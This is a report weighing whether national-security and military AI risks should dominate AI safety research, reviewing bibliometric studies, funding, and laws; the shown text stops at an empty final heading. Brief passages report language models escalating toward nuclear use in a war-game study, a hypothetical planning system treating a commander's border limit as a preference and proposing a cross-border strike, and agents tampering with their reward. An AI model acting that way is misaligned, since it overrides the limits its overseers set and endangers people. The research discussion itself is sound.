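# Should national-security risks come first in AI safety research?

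## What are the three kinds of research, and what is claimed about them?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. The subject drew wide concern from the mid-2000s, when people worried mostly about machines that did not yet exist and would be capable enough to escape human control. The field has since broadened. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) trace that history in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* and point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats even the prevention of malicious use as part of safety.

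Some researchers say that AI safety work has divided between the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend and the regulation of how generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) affects society. They argue that the field overlooks the dangers of AI in war and in rivalry between states. The strong form of this view is that national-security risks should dominate the field.

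### Three areas of research

Technical alignment is research on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and on detecting when it does not. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out five problems. One is scalable oversight, the supervision of a system whose work exceeds what people can check. For example, a model might write more code in a night than its developers can read in a month. A project on scalable oversight might plant known errors in the code and count how many reviewers catch with and without a second model that searches for faults.

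Societal harms are the damage that ordinary use of AI does to people and institutions, such as discrimination, disinformation, dependence or lost work. One standard topic is bias, which *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes as "systematic, unjustified differences" in a language model's behaviour or outputs. Researchers can test a hiring tool for bias by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. A regulator can then require this test before anyone sells the tool. Much of this research is measurement rather than law, so "regulation" describes what people hope to do with the results better than it describes the daily work.

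National-security risks are dangers to a state's survival, population or freedom of action that arise from AI used by its own forces, rival states or non-state attackers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one project on these risks, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five off-the-shelf large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text) played the military and foreign-policy leaders of simulated countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model determined the consequences. All five showed some escalation.

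### Neighbouring terms

National security and international security can conflict. International security is peace and stability among states. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues use the term in roughly that sense in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), though they concede that no definition is universally accepted. Their example of AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold shows the difference. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. A navy that learned to find its rival's submarines would make its own country more powerful, but it would also give the rival a reason to fire early in a crisis. So a call for more "national-security research" could lead to funding for better submarine detection or for a treaty to limit it.

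The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that threats to the whole species require rethinking national security. According to *We're all going to die?*, he proposed "existential security" alongside national and human security, and argued that treating such threats as national-security issues can make them worse.

Military AI is AI that armed forces develop, operate or use, which is close to how Fujimoto and Benz define it. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A criminal who has a chatbot write ransomware is misusing AI, but the chatbot isn't military AI. If an army's supply-planning software makes a bad forecast and sends a convoy into an ambush, that is a failure of military AI but not misuse. When a state uses AI to shut down another state's power grid, that is both military AI and misuse. The distinction matters for remedies because a filter that stops a chatbot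 from helping criminals won't fix an army's faulty software.

Lin and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean preventing unintended harm and "AI security" to mean defending against deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, a checksum (a short number computed from the message) will reveal the error. But an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a model has a safety problem if it gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a security problem if it writes malicious code because an attacker slipped hidden instructions past its filters.

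AI security also differs from national security. Thieves who copy a hospital's diagnostic model breach AI security without harming the state, although a rival government that steals a leading model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) may damage both. Usage is loose everywhere, and Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) observes that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for safety and security. The dispute over priorities only makes sense if "AI safety" has its broad meaning. Under the narrow meaning that Lin and colleagues prefer, attacks by hostile states fall outside the field, so nobody could fault safety researchers for ignoring them.

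### One fault, several areas

The areas overlap even when they are carefully defined. Suppose an army builds a planning system on a commercial language model. A commander orders the system to cut off supplies to a town without crossing the border. The system treats the border as a preference rather than a limit and proposes a strike on a depot across it. An officer with four minutes to decide approves the plan.

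An alignment researcher looking at the strike will see a system that pursued an unintended objective. A national-security analyst will see that a neighbouring state was attacked without any government deciding to do so. Someone who studies societal harms will recognise the officer's habit of approving machine output without checking it, which also occurs in welfare offices and courts. If the enemy had tampered with the system's maps, the same strike would be a failure of AI security. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy institute's memo on the software that advises commanders, lists tampering, bad data and misalignment as problems that can each contribute to a decision to use force, even with a human formally in control. *Off Target* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, also treats alignment as a problem for defence planners.

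A real incident from the spring of 2026 resembles the imaginary one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which relays CNN's story, an American special-operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air, and plans for an armed boarding were under way. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon has issued a statement.

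The chatbot in that account got a fact wrong, as chatbots do for students and lawyers, and nothing suggests that it was attacked or had a hidden goal. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, work that makes the civilian product more accurate is also national-security work.

This makes it hard to measure how much effort each area gets. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for instance, put only about 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled "safety" into its own safety class. Another 31% went into reliability, which includes robustness and explainability, and 32% went into general machine learning because those papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. Some writers also dispute the boundary of the whole field. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* objects to treating AI's contribution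 to biological risk as an AI safety problem for alignment methods to solve, and describes AI as an amplifier of risks that societies already had.

### The argument

The case for putting national security first has five premises:

1. AI safety research has split in two, into technical alignment and the regulation of societal harms.
2. Researchers neglect military and national-security risks.
3. Those risks are the largest that AI poses.
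4. Research can reduce them.
5. Moving effort to them costs less, in work left undone elsewhere, than it gains.

Therefore national-security risks should dominate AI safety research.

"Dominate" could mean two things. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a field's 100 researchers work on national security. If "dominate" means a majority, at least 51 of the 100 should work on it. If it means first claim on additional effort, the 101st researcher should work on national security, and so should each later arrival until a newcomer could do more good elsewhere. In this second sense, national security could deserve priority with only a tenth of the field, and could stop deserving it long before it had half.

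National security can also dominate by purpose rather than by numbers, if all other safety work has to be justified by what it does for the security of the state. This could happen without anyone changing jobs. Alignment research would continue because armies need software that follows orders, and research on bias would continue if someone could show that biased systems weaken the country. A change of name can be a sign of such a shift. In February 2025 the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body, renamed itself the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that a new name may change nothing else, but saw in this one a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

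Whether national-security research makes up most of AI safety research can also depend on how it is defined. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. If uncontrolled AI is included, most alignment research counts as national-security research, which may then already be the majority without any researcher changing topics. That would not address the complaint that too few people study escalation between nuclear powers.

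### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion doesn't depend on the split. A field could neglect the military whether or not it was divided, and a field split in two could still have a thriving security programme in one camp. At most, the split explains how the neglect came about.

Neglect and size matter more, though as evidence rather than strict requirements. When few people work on a problem, the easier discoveries probably haven't been made yet, so one more researcher tends to achieve more. When a risk is large, reducing it by a given fraction is worth more. But it can still make sense for the next researcher to work on a smaller risk if she would make more progress on it, or on a crowded problem if it is big enough. Without the claim about size, it is harder to argue that a risk should get a majority of the field's work, since it is difficult to see why a smaller risk should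 keep that share for long.

The arguments for giving these risks a majority and for giving them first claim both need the last two premises. Moving people to work on the risks gains nothing if research cannot reduce them. The comparison of gains and losses already includes this condition, because a gain of zero cannot exceed a loss.

For the first claim, only the next researcher has to do more good in national security than in her old job. For a majority, the same has to be true of many researchers in turn. In the invented field of 100, it must hold for everyone from the eleventh person on national security to the fifty-first. By the time the fifty-first moves, forty others have already moved and taken the more promising problems, and the teams they left are short of people. Someone can accept all five premises for the eleventh researcher but reject the last one for the thirtieth, which amounts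 to believing that the area needs more researchers but should not dominate.

Dominance as a purpose does not follow from the premises. If true, they imply that security research does a great deal of good, but a discriminatory hiring tool could still be bad for reasons other than weakening the state. Ruling that out requires a further premise about what matters.

### Who says what

Few authors assert the whole argument. Roytburg and Miller describe a split between "safety" and "ethics", but they propose bringing the two together rather than promoting a third area over both. *When Peace Becomes an Externality* distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics and argues that both tend to neglect peace, putting off questions about it until after the research is done.

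More writers claim that national-security risks are neglected, among them Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, and the journalist Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The same complaint is common in other areas. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that corporate laboratories neglect the risks of deployed systems, and finds that only 4% of their papers deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation. *Brainrot* (2026) makes the same complaint about addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop exercising. Claiming that one area is neglected therefore does little to show that it should come first until someone compares it with the other areas.

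Pruet and colleagues say that learning to handle AI's geopolitical effects will be "at least as important" as managing traditional cyber and biological risks. This comparison ranks it high among security problems but does not cover misalignment or societal harms.

Fujimoto and Benz come closest to proposing a programme of work. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research, and they think the common focus on superintelligent AI may not adequately address the immediate military problem. One can agree with all of this and still not think that arms control should come first in AI safety. Fujimoto and Benz argue in four steps, but they never compare what researchers would achieve in arms control with the work those researchers would leave behind.

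## Has AI safety research split into alignment and the regulation of societal harms?

People who say the field has split disagree about what it split into. Roytburg and Miller describe a split between safety and ethics. *Diplomacy in the Age of AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one between technical alignment and moral philosophy, with security and diplomacy left underdeveloped. In Premise 1, the split is between alignment and the regulation of societal harms. Together, five studies that counted papers or traced collaborations support the weaker claim that two groups of researchers seldom write papers together, but that "alignment" and "regulation" describe their work poorly.

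### What the papers are about

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. A second model checked the 8,374 safety and ethics papers and removed those that treated safety or ethics as a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

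The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it passed the number of ethics papers (1,213, or 6.0%). The two groups of papers differ in subject and method. About 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and about 1% of safety papers include studies of people, compared with 11% of ethics papers.

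The research is divided, but very little of the ethics work is about regulation. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance another 23%. Governance and law account for only 4%, or 183 papers in six years.

Among safety papers, 35% are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% on alignment training. Most safety papers count as alignment research only if the term includes interpretability. Topics that plainly fit the term, such as alignment training, scalable oversight and deception, make up about a quarter of safety papers. Adding interpretability and monitoring brings the share to about 62%.

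These labels are imperfect. When Silva and Oduro reran samples with a model from another family, the two models agreed on 98% of the initial decisions to keep or drop a paper. They agreed on only 85% of the later decisions about side notes, and much of that agreement could be due to chance because most papers passed. The scheme also gives each paper only one class, so it cannot show that a paper belongs to both safety and ethics.

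### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the researchers instead. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences over the same years, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the false matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% had only safety keywords, 46% had only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% had both.

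They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group, compared with about half if researchers had chosen partners at random. This is the best evidence of a split.

It is less clear which authors the 83.1% covers, because 51% of those in the network are classed as mixed. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own group. For each collaboration between the two groups, there are therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. That makes 4.92 within the groups for each one between them, and 4.92/5.92 is 83.1%. This matches a calculation with only two groups, so it must either leave out the mixed authors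 or assign each of them to a side. However, one paper with one word from each list is enough to class an author as mixed, so the 51% overstates how many people work in both fields.

The distances between researchers are also smaller than the headline suggests. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Five steps are enough to connect 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels are randomly shuffled. But five steps connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, and 23.6% within safety, so ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group and in-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

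Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. Their control weakens this point, because the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific people link much of the whole network, so they would connect almost any two halves of it.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't measure who reads whom. Safety and ethics researchers do at least attend many of the same conferences. By Silva and Oduro's count, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at the seven general conferences.

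### How the definition changes the result

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, all in highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that includes explainability and robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual). Under the narrow definition, research on stickers that prevent a car's camera from recognising a stop sign would count as reliability research, because the camera runs a specialised vision model. Research on sentences that trick a chatbot would count as safety research. Under the broad definition, both would count as safety research.

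The choice of definition greatly affects the results. On papers that appear in both studies, the narrow scheme matches 81% of the broad scheme's ethics labels but only about 27% of its safety labels. The broad scheme yields 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers, while the narrow one yields nearly two ethics papers for every safety paper. The studies also use different collections of papers, so the definition may not explain the whole difference in these ratios.

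What counts as ethics also depends on the classification. Silva and Oduro count 949 papers on privacy as ethics, more than a fifth of that class. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* puts privacy in the same category as hacking and the theft of model weights. By that rule, a large part of "ethics" would be classified as security instead.

A narrow enough definition of safety also creates a split by itself. If safety means preventing catastrophes from highly capable systems, then research on a biased hiring tool falls outside it, even if the researchers in both areas get along well. Silva and Oduro concede that their finding that work on race counts as ethics is partly true by construction, and they check it with separate measures, such as the words in each abstract. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a wider definition that covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks,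 and under a definition that wide, the same two groups look like specialists within one field.

### Where the two groups came from

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety research began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape control and end human life. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, made preventing human extinction a moral priority and strongly influenced the field.

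Ethics research grew out of studies of systems already in use. Researchers showed in 2018 that face-analysis software made more errors on some combinations of sex and skin colour than on others, and in 2019 that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. This work drew on social science and law and gained its own conferences.

Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI harms now. Engineers on the safety side reply that demands for "justice" are often too vague to build into a model. The dispute became very public in 2023, when the physicist Max Tegmark said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Still, people from both sides supported that year's call for a pause in AI development.

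One side of the debate focuses on present harms to particular groups, and the other on a future catastrophe for everyone. Military AI fits neither description well, because armies already use it and a war between nuclear powers could kill far more people than a biased algorithm. This may be one way the split draws attention away from war, though none of the five studies tests that idea.

### Work that belongs to neither side

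Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the usual division between practical near-term problems and long-term existential ones is too simple. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed references from 11 influential papers, and screened about 2,800 candidates down to 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training scans that cause a medical classifier to fail. Undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward, was the smallest group and included the few papers directly about extinction.

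Some AI safety research, such as making a classifier tolerate bad labels, involves neither aligning a powerful agent nor regulation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review found such work partly because of its search terms. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of robustness research, but not for "fair" or "bias". Their review shows that safety research is varied, but it can't show how far safety research is from ethics research. It also predates most of the field's growth and leaves out the online forums where much alignment research first appears.

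Research on misuse doesn't fit the division either. Silva and Oduro count 673 papers on red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards, or 31% of safety papers. Much of this work is about people trying to make a model do harm, whereas alignment research is mostly about what a model does when nobody is attacking it. In this report's terms, misuse research is closer to AI security, and some of it bears directly on national-security risks.

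Evaluation is another example, because a test suite can measure whether a model lies, insults people or helps to write malware, and so serves both sides. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation.

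The same study suggests a different division, between universities and companies. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities, and university and company researchers wrote surprisingly few papers together. Part of what looks like a disagreement about values may therefore reflect who employs the researchers. A company can readily use a method that makes its model follow instructions, but it has less reason to publish evidence that its product discriminates.

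*Brainrot*, by Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard, is mainly about the neglect of addiction and deskilling, but it also offers another breakdown of safety research. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences for keywords. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of the total) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%). The biggest areas were information hazards, which mostly means false statements by models, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use came third and violent, sexual or illegal content fourth, both far behind. The researchers didn't check the matches by hand and trust only the general trends. Still, factual accuracy, which was also the problem in the false report about the Chinese ship, is one of the largest subjects in their breakdown, and it is hard to assign to either alignment or regulation.

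### What the studies cannot show about war

None of the five studies has a category for military AI or for conflict between states. The right-hand column shows where each study's rules would most likely place a paper on a war game like the one described earlier, in which five language models led simulated countries.

| Study | Nearest categories or keywords | Where a paper on the war game could land |
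|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | Strategy and forecasting; policy and governance; biorisk | Multi-agent safety or policy |
| Roytburg and Miller | "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" (safety); "meaningful human control" (ethics) | Safety, ethics or mixed, depending on its wording |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Privacy and security, which includes misuse and stolen weights | Multi-agent and agentic safety |
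| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Adversarial attacks | Possibly nowhere, because they excluded papers tied to one application |
| *Brainrot* | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Malicious use, if the search picks up "nuclear" |

These studies show no military research, but they would show none even if there were hundreds of papers on it. They therefore provide no evidence for premise 2, that researchers neglect military and national-security risks. Someone could test the premise with fairly little work by adding a category for military and interstate risk to Silva and Oduro's instructions and running both stages again. Rerunning only the second stage would not be enough, since the first may have put a paper on drone targeting into general machine learning.

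A subject can be almost absent from academic conferences and still occupy many people elsewhere, so even a low count of papers would not show that it is neglected. Silva and Oduro found one paper on biological risk among their 2,182 safety papers, two on the control of untrusted models and 14 on scheming and deception. Yet Chalkidis and Søgaard found increasing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats over the last two years in the technical documents that leading developers publish with their models. Military research can be done or published in even more places, including defence laboratories, policy institutes and journals of international relations.

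### Peace as an externality

*When Peace Becomes an Externality*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a reason to expect a gap regardless of the counts. An externality is a harm that falls on people outside a decision, as a factory's smoke falls on its neighbours. The paper observes that armies, security services and surveillance agencies reuse the results of AI research. Safety, ethics and a smaller body of work called "AI for peace" all respond to this, but they disagree about where the harm comes from. The paper argues that safety and ethics researchers leave peace to whoever later applies the technology or makes policy about it. By then, the direction of the research is already set, and people who work on AI for peace have little influence over it. The paper proposes treating peace as a constraint from the start, in both the design and the governance of research.

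In a hypothetical case, a university group builds software that follows a moving person through video. A safety reviewer asks whether it loses track in fog, and an ethics reviewer asks whether it performs worse on people with dark skin. The group fixes both faults, which makes the software more reliable and less discriminatory, but also a better component for a weapon that hunts people. Both reviewers did their jobs correctly, but those jobs didn't include asking who would use the software.

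This argument compares frameworks, so it can't establish how often such cases occur. The word lists in the network study are slight evidence against it. Roytburg and Miller built them from surveys of each field, and the safety list includes "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race", so safety researchers at least recognise the subject. The remedy is also difficult, because software that follows a person through video also helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians, and a constraint strict enough to keep it from armies might keep it from car makers too.

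The argument supports more research on international security but gives no reason to put any one state's security first. A defence ministry might want the tracking software precisely because it makes a better weapon.

### How much of premise 1 survives

Premise 1 is true in a limited sense. Safety researchers and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group, use different evidence and worry about different harms. But "alignment" and "regulation" are inaccurate names for these groups, since few ethics papers are about law and much safety research is about attacks, testing or reliability. The field also includes work outside both groups.

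Ending the split would also do little for the people who raise the complaint. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups equally. But a model that passed this test could still recommend a nuclear strike in a war game.

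## Are military and national-security risks neglected?

Several writers say that people who study the dangers of AI overlook war, but they mean different things. Some say that too few researchers study the subject, others that nobody outside the armed forces tests military AI systems, and others that donors give too little money. One of these complaints can be true while the others are false. Strictly speaking, a problem is neglected only if it gets little effort for its size, so counting people and money cannot settle the question without an estimate of how large the problem is.

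### What the critics mean by neglect

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement, were getting little attention compared with superintelligent AI. They think the weapons should get more, because armies already use them, while the danger from superintelligence rests on more assumptions about the future. They cite a long literature on whether machines should make decisions to kill, and calls for a ban that go back two or three decades. But they think people have missed another risk, that an army that risks fewer soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

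They write that academic concern centred on cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AI, and they leave cyberwarfare out of their own paper, so their complaint covers only part of national security. If they are right, biological weapons and cyberattacks were already getting a good deal of attention. A year later, Badman and Rajan (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, widened the complaint and called AI's effects on combat systems, military decisions and the norms of warfare "understudied".

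The AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, is more concerned about a lack of evidence that military AI works as claimed than about a lack of research papers. Its post on safety and war says the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on the use of AI with the highest stakes. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. According to the institute, only the suppliers know how these systems were evaluated. Engineers in other dangerous industries have to state exactly what a system will do and then show that it does so where people will use it. For instance, the maker of a railway signal might claim that it turns red whenever its power fails, and would have to test this on a real line in winter. The institute wants military AI held to the same standard, with a moratorium on military uses until there is evidence that the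 systems meet it. More academic papers on military AI wouldn't resolve this complaint if outsiders still couldn't test the systems.

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, is mostly concerned with money and people. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes the risks of AI-enabled warfare as "under-studied and under-funded". Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, presented the same argument to effective altruists. It gives three reasons:

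1. The largest organisations work mostly on humanitarian issues, so strategic dangers such as accidental escalation get less attention.
2. The few people who do study strategic dangers receive even less funding, and there is a shortage of talent.
3. The most popular remedy, a treaty against "killer robots", is not the most achievable one.

The third reason is about which remedy would work rather than how much effort people make, since even a very large campaign can pursue the wrong goal. The second is also a problem for donors, because if there are few trained people to hire, extra money won't produce much research until someone trains more.

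*"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, a Current Affairs essay by an AI researcher, makes the broadest accusation, that AI ethics contains "essentially no mention" of war. The essay uses "AI ethics" loosely, to cover work on deceptive AI as well as bias. It attributes this omission to military funding of AI research and a Silicon Valley belief that the United States can be trusted with powerful technology. It also complains that the "bad actors" in safety discussions never include the Pentagon.

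The essay doesn't count papers or researchers, but its point about funding is testable. Most AI conferences ask authors to comment on the possible harms of their work, so researchers could check whether military-funded papers mention weapons less often than similar papers with other funding. The essay's claim that large language models have little current military value is outdated. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding.

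### Who is neglecting them?

Counts of AI safety papers have no category for military AI, so they can't show whether safety researchers ignore it. The Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI safety discuss priorities, offers a rough sign. In December 2025, its *Autonomous weapon* page listed seven posts, the newest about three years old. One urges people who worry about catastrophic risks to care about these weapons, and another is titled "Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons". Authors may have filed other posts on war under other topics, so the list probably understates the interest. Some people also pass over the subject because they have thought about it and disagree that it matters, as the second title suggests.

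AI companies pay much more attention to what criminals and terrorists could do with their products than to what armies do with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set thresholds at which a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry requires stronger safeguards. An army with a contract is a different problem because the company wants to serve it rather than keep it out.

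Some companies limit what armies may do with their AI. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, a retrospective from 2026, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that centred on the company's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop. Such a policy shows that a company has thought about military use, but it isn't research on how two armies' AI systems would interact in a crisis.

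Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, is an exception to the neglect it describes. It has paid for talks between Americans and Chinese about AI, and its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* says that the safety of military AI should be a major priority for grantmakers. Progress on military AI safety may even be easier than on AI safety in general, since officials in Washington already care about national security. Yet Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends funding society's resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players, and technical safety. None of these four headings mentions the military. Talks between rival states would fit under coordination, but a donor who read only the headings might not think of war.

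Good totals for AI safety funding are scarce. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee's open letter calling for more funding, repeats an estimate of $100 million to $200 million a year worldwide and compares it with an American military budget of $820 billion in 2024. The estimate is old and second-hand, and it doesn't separate military topics from others. Nobody seems to have published comparable staff numbers for safety researchers, companies, funders, ministries and think tanks.

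Defence ministries spend far more on AI, but mainly to acquire it. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, AI became a strategic priority at the Pentagon in 2017, when the department set up a team called Project Maven to adopt machine learning faster. For 2027, the Pentagon has asked for $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Guardian's *Pentagon Asks for $54bn in Pivot Towards AI-Powered War* (2026). In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget, which is about $8 billion based on Lee's figure for 2024. The two numbers measure different things, because the Pentagon's request also covers remotely operated systems and drone hardware such as engines and explosives.

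Neither number shows how much the Pentagon spends on finding out whether its AI is safe. If it used 1% of the $54 billion for that, the total would be $540 million, more than twice the upper estimate in Lee's letter for AI safety spending worldwide. The Pentagon could therefore be one of the largest funders of AI safety testing without outsiders knowing it, or it could be spending almost nothing. So the gap between military budgets and safety budgets, which campaigners often quote, is weak evidence of neglect. It shows how fast armies are acquiring AI, which is a reason to worry about the risks, but not how many people study those risks.

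Security specialists disagree about which national-security work is neglected. The historian Philip Zelikow, in an interview with Movroydis for the Hoover Institution in early 2025, divided the national-security agenda for AI into three parts. The first is military uses such as finding targets, which he set aside because "a lot of people are working on that", including on rules for autonomous systems. The second is checking whether commercial models could help to cause a catastrophe. The third is working out the worst that an enemy could do with advanced AI and preparing countermeasures. An enemy might, for example, train a model on satellite data that no commercial developer uses, so testing commercial models wouldn't reveal the danger. Zelikow said that the American government was not doing enough work on this.

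His remark about "a lot of people" seems to contradict the critics, but he grouped those who adapt AI for armies with those who write rules for it. Many people could be adapting it while too few write the rules. His remark is also compatible with the AI Now Institute's complaint, because a ministry can employ thousands of people on targeting software and still let no outsider test it.

### What laws and reports leave out

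Two of the main European agreements on AI exclude military uses. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company therefore has no duties under the Act for a system that only picks targets for artillery. But if it sells the same face-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act still applies to the police's use.

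The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law (Article 3(2)). The convention excludes national defence altogether (Article 3(4)).

Governments guard their control over defence, and the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so these exemptions don't show that lawmakers overlooked the military. They also don't measure how many researchers study military AI, but they probably affect research indirectly. The AI Act requires sellers of high-risk civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to test and document them. This creates paid work for people who know how to test for bias, and a reason to develop better tests. The Act creates no such demand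 for targeting software. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would break international law, which fills part of the gap, but they don't have to publish their findings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a better guide to what experts think the field covers. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. None of its eight sections on risks is devoted to how armed forces use AI. Four cover malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), two cover malfunctions, and two cover effects on jobs and human autonomy.

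The report's scope partly explains this. Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, so they include a language model that advises a general but not a specialised image recogniser in a drone. The report also discusses some topics that matter to armies, such as hacking by groups with links to states, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny.

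Societal harms also receive less coverage than before. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the new one to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say it should complement broader assessments, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel. A researcher who studies discrimination could therefore make much the same complaint about the report as one who studies war.

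Military uses of AI are missing from the table of contents of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the survey that AI safety researchers are most likely to read, but other surveys of global dangers do cover them. The Global Challenges Foundation's report on catastrophic risks, published two months earlier, has a whole chapter on the subject, *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025). Garcia considers integrating AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons to be the most serious long-term risk.

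### Which parts are neglected?

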